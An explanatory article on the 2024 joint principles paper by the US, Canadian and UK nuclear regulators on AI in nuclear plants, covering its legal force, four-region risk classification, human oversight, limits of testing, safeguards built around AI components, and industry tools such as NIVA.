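# The US, Canadian and UK nuclear regulators' joint paper on artificial intelligence

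## What is the joint paper, and does anyone have to follow it?

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* is a short paper of principles that three nuclear regulators published together in September 2024: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It has no legal force. Its main idea is that nobody can yet measure how often an AI component will fail, so the safety of a plant that uses one has to depend on where the AI is placed, what surrounds it and who can check its output.

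### What a licensee has to show

Nuclear regulators oversee the companies that build and run reactors. ONR (2024), a policy paper on AI, describes the regulator's core function as protecting the public by making sure that companies meet safety and security standards. ONR assesses companies' plans, inspects their sites, grants or withholds permission for particular activities, and takes enforcement action when they fall short. The licensee, which British documents often call the "dutyholder", is legally accountable for a nuclear site or activity. It can delegate some oversight work to its suppliers but keeps the legal accountability, so it cannot pass that accountability to the developer of an AI tool it buys.

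The licensee must also show that it has the risks under control and explain how. In Britain it does this in a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for software that points out possible weld flaws to a human inspector would therefore not cover the same software approving welds on its own. The nearest American equivalent is the safety analysis report, which applicants base on requirements in federal regulations, as the NRC reviewer Norbert Carte (2024) explained in *NRC R&D Grants*.

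The protection system, the equipment that shuts a reactor down when measurements pass set limits, is one of the most important things such a document has to cover. The system follows fixed rules, and operators can learn exactly what it will do. Engineers still practise defence in depth, which means building several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one.

Layers of protection must be independent to give their full benefit. Suppose that each of two layers fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the failures are unrelated, both layers will fail together only once in 10,000 times. A common-cause failure, one fault that disables several supposedly separate systems at once, can raise that rate back towards one in 100. Four copies of the same trained model would protect a plant against a broken computer, but not against a gap in the training data,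 because all four would make the same mistake. The three regulators raise this risk for AI systems that companies install across several reactor sites.

### Goals and prescriptions

Regulators differ in how far they tell a licensee what to do. Under goal-setting regulation, the regulator states the outcome, and the licensee chooses a method and justifies it. ONR calls the British regime "goal-setting and non-prescriptive" and technology-neutral, so the same principles apply to AI as to any other technology. Licensees have a legal duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

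A prescriptive rule specifies the method, such as a particular calculation or a test at set intervals by someone with a particular certificate. Inspectors can check compliance easily, but the rule may exclude technology that its drafters did not foresee. Goal-setting allows the new technology but leaves the licensee to justify it, which can also be a burden. A government taskforce concluded in 2025 that British safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to ONR in *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026).

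The evidence only partly supports casting the United States as the prescriptive opposite of Britain. Some NRC regulations prescribe methods, such as physics-based models of a reactor's emergency core cooling system and of fracture toughness (a material's resistance to cracking). A model that has only learned patterns from data might not qualify. But most NRC requirements call for an action without specifying that a human must perform it, according to a contractor's review described in Nuclear Engineering International. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who helped write the joint paper, called the existing regulations "fairly flexible" on AI at an event covered in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

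The NRC's process for reviewing licence applications creates a further difficulty. *Status report on regulatory criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says those reviews rest partly on a quantitative assessment of the design against safety goals, and notes that the framework does not explicitly address AI. Even if the rules are worded flexibly, a component whose failure rate nobody can measure is hard to include in such an assessment.

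In the joint paper, the regulators attribute the differences between their regulatory styles to each country's history, politics, economy and circumstances. They do not describe those styles, but link to each agency's account of its framework.

### How the paper came about

The three agencies set up an informal relationship in March 2022 to share what they knew about "disruptive, innovative and emerging technologies", according to the CNSC's project web page, *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. At the CNSC, that label also covers fusion, drones and additive manufacturing. AI soon stood out as a shared interest. The CNSC's *A Study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on Artificial Intelligence Applications* describes a Canadian concern that companies wanted to use AI before the regulator could work out what to require of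 it. The study's example is predictive maintenance, where a plant replaces a part only when an AI system's analysis of sensor data indicates that it should. The savings could be very large, but the regulator did not yet know enough to assess the risk.

A working group followed in November 2022. *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, a CNSC presentation by Laura Lynne Churchill (2024), lists its members as Kevin Lee, a CNSC policy officer; Andrew White, an ONR inspector who specialises in electrical and control equipment; and Dennis. These three and Daniel Finnigan of ONR were the principal authors. The agencies released the paper simultaneously on their websites on 5 September 2024, the date the CNSC gives. ONR said in its announcement, *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector*, that this was the first time regulators from different countries had worked together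 on principles for AI in the nuclear sector.

The medical-device regulators of the same three countries had already agreed on principles for machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness* (Dennis, 2025) draws this parallel and presents the nuclear paper as a set of principles to use while there are no consensus standards, which are technical standards agreed on by industry, regulators and other experts.

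The joint paper defines AI as technologies that can learn from data or experience to do work that would otherwise take human intelligence. A conventional program with fixed rules doesn't learn, so it falls outside the definition no matter how complicated it is. The definition covers image-recognition tools and large language models, whether the model stays fixed after training or keeps changing as new data arrive. The regulators also distinguish an AI component, such as a neural network, from an AI system, which is any system that contains one. Much of their later advice depends on this distinction, because an engineer can often learn a good deal about how the whole system will behave without being able to predict what the component will do.

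They wrote for a wide readership: AI developers, end users, companies applying for licences, existing licensees, and regulators themselves. After sorting AI uses into four regions by the seriousness of a failure and the degree of autonomy, they take up five topics:

- how far existing safety and security engineering principles apply to AI
- human and organisational factors, such as training and misplaced trust
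- architecture, meaning how the AI connects to the rest of the plant
- management of the AI over its life, from design through retraining
- documentation of the case that the system is safe and secure

An annex lists existing standards and guidance that a developer might start from.

### What force it has

Nobody has to follow the joint paper. In a disclaimer at the front, the regulators tell readers not to treat it as a requirement or as guidance, and add that any future guidance or rules on AI will go through each agency's usual process.

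The joint paper is not guidance, so following it gives a company less assurance than following an American regulatory guide. Neither binds a licensee, but a regulatory guide typically describes a method that NRC staff already accept, so a company that follows it has some idea how the review will go. A company could attend to every principle in the joint paper and still be refused. If the CNSC accepts a use of AI, ONR and the NRC may each make their own assessment and reach a different answer. The three agencies undertake only to harmonise their approaches as far as is practicable.

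The law that already governs nuclear sites does apply to AI, however, and the joint paper gives some idea of what a regulator will want to know. It describes a hypothetical operator who wants an AI system in the control room to help staff make decisions. No standard covers that case specifically. A regulator could still reasonably expect the operator to find the closest standards, such as those on control rooms and software safety, identify where they don't fit, and deal with the remaining risk. An operator who skipped these steps would breach nothing in the joint paper, but would probably struggle to write a convincing safety case.

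Such a paper can also change what companies are willing to propose. ONR has observed that some people in the industry never suggest a better method because they assume a regulator will refuse it. The joint paper should make this less common, because in it three regulators publicly say that they see potential benefits in AI and explain their concerns. The timing also helped. ONR reported in April 2024 that nobody in the British civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to deliver a critical safety or security function, so designers could read the principles before they had much work to undo.

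A common list of topics may also save some duplicated work for a supplier who hopes to sell one design in several countries. The agencies cooperate on other matters while keeping their separate powers. The NRC reports that its staff exchange information with ONR about Holtec's SMR-300 reactor design, and that in April 2026 it issued a joint report with the CNSC on qualification examinations for reactor operators.

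The joint paper's five topics show applicants what to write about but set no threshold for the evidence, so a company cannot tell from the paper when it has done enough. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, acknowledged that without guidance both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

### The NRC's check of its own rules

If the joint paper adds no rules, much depends on whether the existing ones are adequate for AI. The NRC began to examine this in June 2023, while the working group was still drafting the paper, and published the result in October 2024 (ML24290A059). It reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides across all its programmes. In its summary, the NRC called the framework "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI, but said clarification or further guidance might help in some areas.

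A contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, did the analysis. It started with the guides because they often go into more detail than the regulations. For each one, the analysts asked whether a licensee could use AI for anything within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that, and whether it gave a reviewer adequate help in evaluating the AI. They then searched the regulations for conflicts that matched the problems they had found.

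They identified 71 guides with potential gaps, at most about one in seven, and sorted the gaps into eight categories, which Nuclear Engineering International describes in some detail. Five of the eight cover guides written as if people will do the work. Some guides refer implicitly to actions by operators and technicians. Others, in the largest category, refer implicitly to staff carrying out periodic tests and monitoring. A third group reserves radiation-safety tasks for certified professionals. A fourth explains how to keep a control room habitable, which would matter less in a plant that ran without anyone in it. The fifth concerns operator training, which might have to change if AI took over some of the controls.

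The remaining three categories concern evidence. The analysts found too little guidance on how to evaluate calculations that use AI. They expected AI in safety systems to need fuller testing before a plant starts up, including tests of how the software malfunctions. They found that guides on safety-related software applied to AI about as well as to other software, but might need a supplement.

"Generally sufficient" therefore means mainly that the rules leave room for AI. It is less certain whether NRC staff could judge an AI application when one arrived, and the contractor's recommendations suggest that they needed more guidance. The contractor proposed new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, designs that fail safely, and the testing and documentation of AI calculations. It also suggested studying other federal agencies and running a pilot programme.

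An NRC working group then weighed nine ways of responding. Dennis reported that by September 2025 it favoured relatively light instruments, including research letters, interim guidance, a desk guide for staff and a single regulatory guide for AI in general. Writing new regulations and making no changes were among its least preferred options. At an NRC workshop in September 2024, companies asked for regulatory sandboxes, according to Taylor Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. In these structured exercises, regulators and companies work through a realistic application before anyone seeks approval for it. ONR had already piloted one.

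Research that ONR commissioned in 2021 had already reached a similar view of Britain's rules, finding ONR's approach to AI fundamentally sound and suggesting improvements. In both countries, the regulator commissioned the study of its own framework, and did so before either country had much experience of AI in safety-critical roles. The studies are therefore better evidence that the rules do not block AI than that the rules would catch a bad system.

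### What has followed

In December 2024 the three agencies were considering a second joint paper. According to Churchill, it would have explained how their views remained aligned and covered AI combined with digital twins (computer models that mirror a physical plant), drones and robotics, remote operation, and security. It appears not to have been published. The NRC's account of the collaboration, last reviewed on 5 November 2026, lists only the 2024 paper.

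The NRC has also taken the principles to other partners. With France's nuclear safety authority, ASNR, and GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, it is developing a method for using and evaluating natural language processing, software that analyses written text, in regulators' work. Each partner is contributing a case study. In the American one, software would help classify the narrative descriptions in reports of events at nuclear plants, while experts would keep the final judgement. The tools serve the regulator and do not run any part of a plant, so the project will test the principles where mistakes would have fairly limited consequences. It may therefore be of limited value to a licensee who wants to use AI near a reactor's controls.

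The NRC's website uses the term "super intelligence", or "SI", where the joint paper uses "artificial intelligence". The change comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the older term. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* page explains that the two names refer to the same technologies, so the new one does not indicate how capable the systems are. The order also keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

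## How does the paper decide how much scrutiny an AI system needs?

The CNSC, ONR and NRC set no threshold for evidence in their joint paper, but they sort AI systems into four regions that indicate which systems will need the most evidence.

| Region | Effect on safety or security if the AI fails | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Little or none | People, with help from the AI | A search tool for old training material (illustrative) |
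| Two | Little or none | The AI, with a human supervisor at most | A system that adjusts the heating in a site's offices (illustrative) |
| Three | Could be significant | People, with help from the AI | A system that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems (from the joint paper) |
| Four | Could be significant | The AI, with a human supervisor at most | AI-optimised control and protection algorithms (from the joint paper) |

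A developer may have more flexibility in region one but should expect closer scrutiny as the possible consequences grow. The regulators put AI decisions that a person supervises on the same side of the chart as unsupervised decisions, rather than with AI advice, because people may have less time to respond to a fault once the AI replaces their judgement.

"Autonomy" has a narrower meaning in the joint paper than in everyday speech. A protection system acts without waiting for anyone's approval, but the paper classes it as automation because it follows fixed rules. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or foresaw, which makes it much harder to check. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the London consultancy Adelard, points out that if engineers could specify the right response to every possible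 input, they could probably do the job without AI. Without that specification, nobody can list all the ways the AI might fail.

### Time to check

Regions three and four differ in whether anyone has time to check the output before it takes effect. Suppose a region three system drafts a maintenance plan for the pumps that cool a reactor in an emergency. Engineers can compare the plan with the manufacturer's instructions, ask a colleague to review it and reject it if necessary. If they miss an error, a pump may be unable to start, and months could pass before anyone finds out. The regulators therefore want a robust process for verifying everything a region three system produces.

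People have no such opportunity when an algorithm adjusts a reactor's controls from second to second. They might be able to verify each adjustment in principle, but not within a reasonable time. In region four, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to contain its failures.

If time is what separates region three from region four, calling a system "advisory" doesn't settle where it belongs. A control-room assistant that recommends a response to an alarm leaves the decision to the operator. On a quiet shift, the operator can check the recommendation against the procedure. With several alarms sounding and a few minutes to act, the operator may have to accept or ignore it without checking. The assistant then has the same problem as a region four system, though it looks like a region three system. The regulators do not discuss this case, but it follows from the distinction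 they draw.

The regulators also suggest classifying a tool under a plant's existing safety scheme by asking whether it could introduce a fault, whether it could miss an existing one, and whether someone can verify its output by other means. For example, an AI system that writes control software might introduce a fault, while one that screens inspection images might miss a crack.

Neither axis of the chart has a scale. The regulators present the chart as one way to consider risk and do not say how to quantify it. Two competent assessors could therefore put the same system in different regions, and nothing in the joint paper would show which was right.

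### The turbine example

The turbine example shows how easily an assessor could misjudge how much scrutiny a system needs. In this example, an AI system analyses maintenance data from a nuclear plant's turbine, which steam drives to generate electricity, and determines whether staff could do some maintenance tasks less often. The turbine is not a safety system, so the obvious consequence of a bad recommendation is a repair bill.

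But less maintenance could mean more spurious turbine trips, which are unnecessary automatic shutdowns. A turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip, and each reactor trip is a demand on the protection system. The regulators note that avoiding undue stress on that system is a key safety principle.

An example with invented numbers shows why. The number of times a year that protection fails when the plant needs it is roughly the number of demands a year multiplied by the chance of failure on each demand. Suppose the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands. With one demand a year, the plant can expect such a failure about once in 100,000 years. With three a year, it can expect one about every 33,000 years, so the risk triples even though the protection system hasn't changed.

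To classify the system properly, an assessor has to trace the effects of a bad recommendation through the plant until they reach a safety function, or show that they never do. An assessor who looked only at the equipment connected to the AI would have missed any effects beyond the turbine. The regulators warn that existing engineering practices may not reveal such secondary effects.

A companion study for ONR, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), makes the second option an explicit requirement. A company that says its AI does not affect safety functions would need a "tangible argument for non-interference". Adelard also extends the concern to people, since repeated false alarms from an AI system can stress operators as well as equipment.

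Adelard lists predictive maintenance, which is similar to what the joint paper's turbine system does, among its possible examples of minimal safety risk. This is compatible with the joint paper's treatment of the turbine system, because Adelard's category only covers systems whose developers can show that failures would not put undue stress on safety systems. That might be fairly easy to show for a tool that recommends extra maintenance, but harder for one that recommends less. The regulators discuss the turbine system under regions one and two and ask the operator to manage the added risk proportionately. They do not specify how many extra reactor trips would move it into region three.

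### When a human check is real

In region three, safety depends on people catching the AI's mistakes, and the joint paper gives several reasons why they might not. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their control panels, readily see when a circuit is not working as expected, and compare one instrument with another. Many AI systems, however, are black boxes that give users an output with little information about how it came from the input.

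When people can't see how an AI system reaches its results, some may second-guess everything it produces, and the plant then gets little benefit from it. Others may assume it is always right. The regulators describe how this can happen gradually, as a person monitoring a system that usually works well stops paying attention and is no longer an effective backup. Human monitoring could therefore become less reliable as the AI becomes more reliable, and a plant that counted the two as separate layers of protection would be overestimating its safety.

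The regulators want plants to find a level of trust between these extremes and to manage it throughout the system's life. They suggest displays that show how uncertain an output is, alarms for questionable performance, conventional software as a guardrail, and better training. They do not explain how a plant would measure whether its staff trusted the AI too much. A plant could insert known errors into the output and count how many the reviewers caught.

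Designers also need to treat supervision as work, because when they give a function to a machine, they usually give a person the job of watching it. The regulators say this job is particularly hard with AI because it is unclear how to reliably identify the AI's limitations and faults. They add that the person may or may not be responsible for what the machine does, which could affect how regulators license reactor operators.

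Handing over control creates a further risk. The joint paper advises designers to work out how the person or the AI will recognise that someone needs to step in, how control will pass to that person, and when and how it can return to the AI. Adelard compares this to the job of a safety driver in a self-driving car, who has to notice that the car is driving unsafely while there is still time to stop it. A human in the loop is an adequate safeguard only if they can both notice the problem and intervene in time.

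People can also step in when they shouldn't. An AI system may reach its goal by an unconventional route, and its first moves may look just like a failure. An operator who interrupts a sound plan halfway through could leave the plant in a worse state than if either the AI or the operator had acted alone.

Training has to cover more than normal use of the system. The regulators say staff may need to learn how to recognise AI failures, take control or correct the output, and bring the AI back into service. If the AI changes while in use, the training may have to change too.

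The regulators also advise plants to consider keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists, and enough trained people to provide backup. An engineer who has approved AI-drafted maintenance plans for five years without writing one may no longer know what a good plan should contain. Adelard warns that the whole nuclear sector could slowly lose safety skills, and thinks the problem needs long-term attention even where an AI system has almost no direct effect on safety. Like the extra turbine trips, this effect is indirect, but it would be harder to spot because no single event would reveal it.

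### Failures that nobody notices

Adelard's route map builds on the four regions and focuses on the systems that control and monitor a plant. It replaces the joint paper's two levels of autonomy with four. It rates informative and advisory systems, which take no action themselves, as low risk, systems with limited control as medium risk, and fully autonomous systems as high risk. Adelard recommends developing and trying out assurance methods on systems up to limited control before moving to fully autonomous ones.

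These ratings are relative, and Adelard cautions that even an informative or advisory system could pose a high risk if it might mislead operators about a critical operation. Adelard's other table helps identify such systems by combining the severity of a failure with the chance that someone or something will notice it.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
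| Monitors or people would probably notice the failure at once or soon after | Low | Low | Medium |
| The failure would probably go unnoticed for some time | Low | Medium | High |

The joint paper's chart has no axis for detectability, although the regulators mention the danger of an "unrevealed error" in region three. When detectability is a separate factor, the developer of a system with a significant impact on safety can lower its rating from high to medium by making failures easier to detect, without making them rarer.

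Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of this table because it may be hard to determine for AI, especially for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The frequency may also change when a developer retrains the model. The table's ratings, like the joint paper's chart, are therefore not a calculation of risk. Adelard also opposes using discrete levels to describe how hard a system is to assure, because the difficulty depends on the kind of AI and on fast-moving research.

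The two sets of ratings can conflict. An advisory system whose errors are serious and hard to notice gets a low rating for autonomy and a high one for consequences. Adelard gives no rule for combining them. The high rating seems the better guide, because the low one depends on a person catching the errors.

The hard-to-notice failures that Adelard describes include output that is plausible but wrong. Language models can produce such output in fluent, confident prose, and readers may believe the model understands the plant when it does not. Giving reviewers more time to check helps only if they have a reason to doubt the answer or check it against something independent.

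*AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* (Mapes, Giraud and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example from Idaho National Laboratory, a test of a system that could help a plant apply for permission to raise its power output. The system searched 20 documents, totalling 6,662 pages, for passages relevant to a question and gave them to a language model to write an answer. When the researchers asked for the design pressure of the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident, it answered 55 pounds per square inch, but the correct figure for that plant was 54.

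The wrong figure came from a generic document for plants of that type, where it stood in square brackets, probably to show that each plant should substitute its own value. The error was small but in the unsafe direction, since it made the containment look slightly stronger than it was designed to be. Because the answer matched the passage that the system had retrieved, a reviewer who checked it against that passage might well have approved it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer had to know what the brackets meant, or that the plant's own safety analysis report took precedence.

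In another test, the system gave the right pressure but cited a table that did not contain it. In a third, it was right that the containment's water sprays reduce pressure, but it expanded "MSLB" (main steam line break) as "Minor Stationary Leak". A nuclear engineer would probably spot the invented term at once, and anyone who opened the table would see that the citation was wrong. The pressure of 55 is the most worrying of these errors because the obvious check would seem to confirm it.

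These tests do not measure how often a current tool makes such mistakes, because Mapes and colleagues used a small Microsoft model that is now well out of date and worded some questions to bring out particular failures. A stronger model might well have recognised the brackets as placeholders. But more recent work suggests that the problem has not gone away. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has built a prototype that checks its answers for invented content and adds citations. EPRI (2026) reported that in initial testing the prototype answered 80% of a set of expert-curated questions correctly or partly correctly.

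### Where NIVA fits

American nuclear plants now have access to a tool of this general kind. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), developed with three industry bodies: the Electric Power Research Institute, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that NIVA combines models trained on public NRC documents with private industry material, including operating records and corrective procedures for equipment.

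It launched with two assistants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The Knowledge Assistant answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, and users can ask it about the results. The industry tried both for six months before the launch. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants.

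NIVA is available to every commercial plant that belongs to the industry bodies, but there is no public count of how many use it. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that companies have offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors this year and that most have accepted. This covers AI products in general, including those of Nuclearn, a rival company that reports more than 65 US partners.

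IEEE Spectrum also reported that the NIVA and Nuclearn models report to humans and stay well away from plant operations. That rules out regions two and four. Whether a use falls in region one or three depends on what the user does with the answer. An employee who asks for the history of a regulation before a meeting is using NIVA in region one. An engineer who asks how other plants repaired a faulty emergency generator, and then plans a repair, is using it to help maintain a safety system, which is the joint paper's example of region three. A plant therefore needs to classify each use of NIVA separately.

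The industry tends to describe such tools in terms that suggest they belong in region one. At an NRC workshop, Slider and Voelsing (2025), in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, said that many current uses fall outside NRC requirements, and gave "efficient access to information" as an example. They also said that companies keep a human in the loop for validation and decisions. Both statements may be accurate, but looking up the containment pressure is also a form of access to information.

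NIVA's main safeguard is that its answers carry citations, which staff can check. Checking them should expose an invented figure or a citation to the wrong table. It would be less likely to catch a passage that is genuine but does not apply to the plant, and it would not reveal a relevant event that the search missed. Nuclear Engineering International reported that testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California had proved that Atomic Canyon's AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but gave no error rate. For work on safety equipment, NIVA seems to fall between medium and high in Adelard's table, depending on how much the user already knows.

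A third assistant, for troubleshooting, would move NIVA further into region three. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, wrote that it would produce AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. His schedule listed it for the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assistant will suggest where equipment may have failed and take staff through the problem step by step, with citations to check before they do any physical work. US plants often have a fixed time to restore failed safety equipment before they must shut the reactor down, so staff could be under considerable pressure to accept a convincing diagnosis.

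## How can a plant be safe if nobody knows how often its AI fails?

In their joint paper, the CNSC, ONR and NRC say that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of their safety. The regulators still think many uses of AI could be safe, because a nuclear plant can get its safety from the equipment and people around the AI component.

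### The limits of testing

As an illustration that is not from the joint paper, suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that an AI component fails less than once in 10,000 demands. It would need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure, because a component that failed at exactly that rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. At this confidence level, the number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the target failure probability. If one test fails, the company needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure.

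If a simulator can generate and score the tests, it might run 30,000 in one night. But companies often want AI for jobs whose results no conventional program can check. Adelard points out that a person then has to define the right answer for each test or review the output. At five minutes each, 30,000 tests would take one person 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work.

The tests must also represent the conditions the component will face in the plant, which is harder to arrange. Sensor failures and accidents are rare in operating records, so a company may have few real examples of the situations where it most needs the AI to work. Developers often split one dataset into training and test sets, so any gap in the data affects both. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that learns to recognise a hospital's name on a scan, because most of the positive cases came from that hospital.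 This model would score very well on tests drawn from the same scans.

Statisticians can calculate an AI's failure rate in the situations covered by its tests. The regulators say that no method exists because there is no generally accepted way to turn that result into a failure rate for the plant.

The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, but engineers have other evidence about it. They can trace each requirement to a part of the program. They can also test the values at which its behaviour should change, such as the temperature that sets off an alarm, and infer what it does in between. Adelard warns that AI can have defects far from any boundary an engineer would think to test. British safety cases for computer-based systems normally rest on evidence of excellent development practice and on independent checks of the finished product. AI weakens both, because good practice for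 developing it is still unsettled and independent assessors can often do little more than test the trained model as a black box.

Retraining a model can invalidate its earlier test results. A change to the training data may alter the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs, and the order of the data can also affect it. Adelard therefore expects any change to the training process to require complete revalidation, so the company in the example would have to start its 30,000 tests again.

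### Building safety around the AI

The CNSC, ONR and NRC advise designers to consider first whether they need AI. Engineering standards call for technology that suits the job and is as simple as possible, so that engineers can understand how it might fail. Where AI can do something simpler technology cannot, simple equipment alongside it may be able to prevent its unknown failures from causing harm.

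The designers then do a gap analysis, comparing the AI system with existing standards. For the regulators' hypothetical control-room assistant, the designers might find a clause in a software standard that calls for evidence of which part of the program meets each requirement. A developer can't provide this for a neural network. The operator could address such a gap with AI-based techniques that give some confidence about how the assistant might fail, or with conventional systems to which the standards fully apply. Conventional systems should be easier to defend, because a remedy that contains AI needs its own justification.

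The most useful measure is probably to limit what the AI can do. The regulators suggest that conventional systems could restrict its inputs and outputs, so that operators can trust the whole system without trusting the AI. Suppose an AI controller adjusts a pump to save energy, and engineers have shown that any flow between 90% and 100% of the normal rate is safe. A simple device blocks every command outside that range. The AI may still waste energy, but it cannot set a dangerous flow, however often it makes mistakes.

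If the AI controls several settings, engineers have to set limits that make every combination of permitted values safe. Adelard also warns that an AI controller may overreact to small fluctuations in its inputs and make its output oscillate, so the pump might need a limit on how fast its speed can change. Limits alone don't justify using AI, because, as Adelard observes, a random number generator could also stay within them. The company still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

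Isolation separates the AI from systems it doesn't need to influence. For example, a designer could give it no way to send commands to the protection system.

The regulators also want continuous monitoring of both the AI and the plant, covering such things as error rates and attempts to manipulate the system. Adelard describes three places to put a monitor, each with a weakness:

- A monitor on the inputs can easily check that a temperature is within range, but may be unable to tell whether the light in a photograph is good enough for the AI to interpret it.
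- A monitor on the AI's internal state usually depends on the AI itself. Some models give a confidence score with each answer, but there is little evidence that the score matches the chance of being right.
- A monitor on the outputs generally cannot tell whether an answer is correct, because nobody has specified the right answer for every input.

An output monitor can still be valuable because recognising a safe answer is often easier than finding the best one. For example, an AI system might propose hundreds of designs for a component, and conventional modelling software would reject the bad ones. Adelard thinks such a system could be justifiable even if most of its proposals failed, provided the checks were sound.

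The regulators see advantages in dividing an AI system into modules, each with a defined function. Engineers can then trace a fault to one module and stop it from affecting the rest. A single large model may find patterns across more kinds of data, but its behaviour is harder to diagnose.

The plant also keeps its independent layers of defence. The regulators expect the usual methods to remain useful, including spare equipment, equipment of different designs, and physical separation. But Adelard notes that even versions of a model trained on different parts of the data could share larger flaws, such as incomplete requirements.

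### What the argument depends on

An example with invented numbers shows how these measures can make up for an unknown failure rate. At most once a year, an AI controller pushes the plant into a state where the protection system has to act. The protection system is independent of the AI and fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. The plant can then expect at most one accident of this kind in 10,000 years. The calculation uses only a limit on how often the AI's failures become dangerous, not the probability that the AI will fail on a given decision.

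Now suppose that 1% of the AI's faults also disable the protection system. If the AI has one fault a year, the plant can expect an accident about once in 100 years. Accidents would be 100 times more frequent, even though the protection system might perform as well as before in its own tests.

If the AI and the protection system share a sensor that reads too low, the AI may let the plant overheat while the protection system does nothing. Such faults would be hard to rule out by testing, because even if only one AI fault in 10,000 disabled the protection, the accident rate would double. Engineers have to establish that the two systems are independent mainly through the design, for example by giving them separate sensors, computers and power supplies. They also have to check that the AI cannot put the plant into a state that the protection system's designers never considered.

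The limit on demands matters just as much. If the AI made 100 dangerous demands a year, the plant could expect an accident about once in 100 years even with perfect independence. A claim of one demand a year is far easier to support than a claim of one failure in 10,000. By the same rule of three, three years of operation without a dangerous demand would support the one-a-year claim with 95% confidence, as long as neither the AI nor the conditions changed.

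The plant still has to be safe during those three years. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better. A designer could also enforce the limit with a conventional switch that disconnects the AI after its first dangerous demand and keeps it disconnected for a year. This would work however badly the AI behaved, but only if the plant could run without it.

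A more cautious approach is to judge the plant's safety without counting on the AI at all. The trade magazine Operations Engineer reported advice that users should assume an AI component has failed wherever its failure could have significant consequences. Designers must then show that the rest of the plant could cope.

### Where the approach runs out

The CNSC, ONR and NRC acknowledge that a company may find it very hard to justify using AI where a failure would be too serious or where conventional technology could not provide an effective backup. They say better methods of design and analysis may eventually make such uses acceptable, but developers would first have to demonstrate those methods clearly.

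Limits on output work well for a controller whose dangerous actions engineers can define in advance. They do little for an AI system that has to detect an accident, because its dangerous failure is to do nothing, so the plant would need another detector. They also do little for written advice, since no simple device can tell whether a paragraph about repairing a pump is safe to follow. People have to check the advice, and plausible errors are hard to spot.

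At the other extreme, the benefit of AI may clearly outweigh the risk. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed enclosure with gloves built into its walls so workers can handle hazardous material inside. If an AI system did the handling, it might damage the enclosure, but that risk could be negligible compared with the benefit of exposing workers to less radiation.

The regulators also advise designers to plan for recovery from failures. If a robot jammed and workers had to open the enclosure to free it, they might receive a larger dose than the robot had saved them. Adelard considers a case of this kind infeasible if failure or recovery would be far more hazardous than the original task. The comparison also requires at least a rough idea of how often the robot would fail, unless its design rules out serious damage. A robot too weak to break the enclosure would be much easier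 to justify than a strong one that rarely makes mistakes.

### After installation

A model may become less accurate over time even if nobody changes it. Data drift occurs when the training data no longer represent the data the plant produces, perhaps because a sensor has aged. Model drift occurs when the model no longer represents what it was meant to describe, which could happen if a plant replaced a pump with one that vibrates differently as it wears out. The regulators suggest automated monitoring to detect both. Developers can make a model less sensitive to drift by training it on a wider range of data, but Adelard says this may make it somewhat less accurate under normal conditions.

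Retraining may correct the drift, but it can also introduce new biases or overfitting, in which the model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. A plant may have to choose between an old model that is getting worse and a new one it has not yet tested properly.

A model that keeps learning in service is even harder to justify, because evidence of its past performance can quickly go out of date. Adelard would restrict such models to uses where the plant can tolerate whatever the model does in future.

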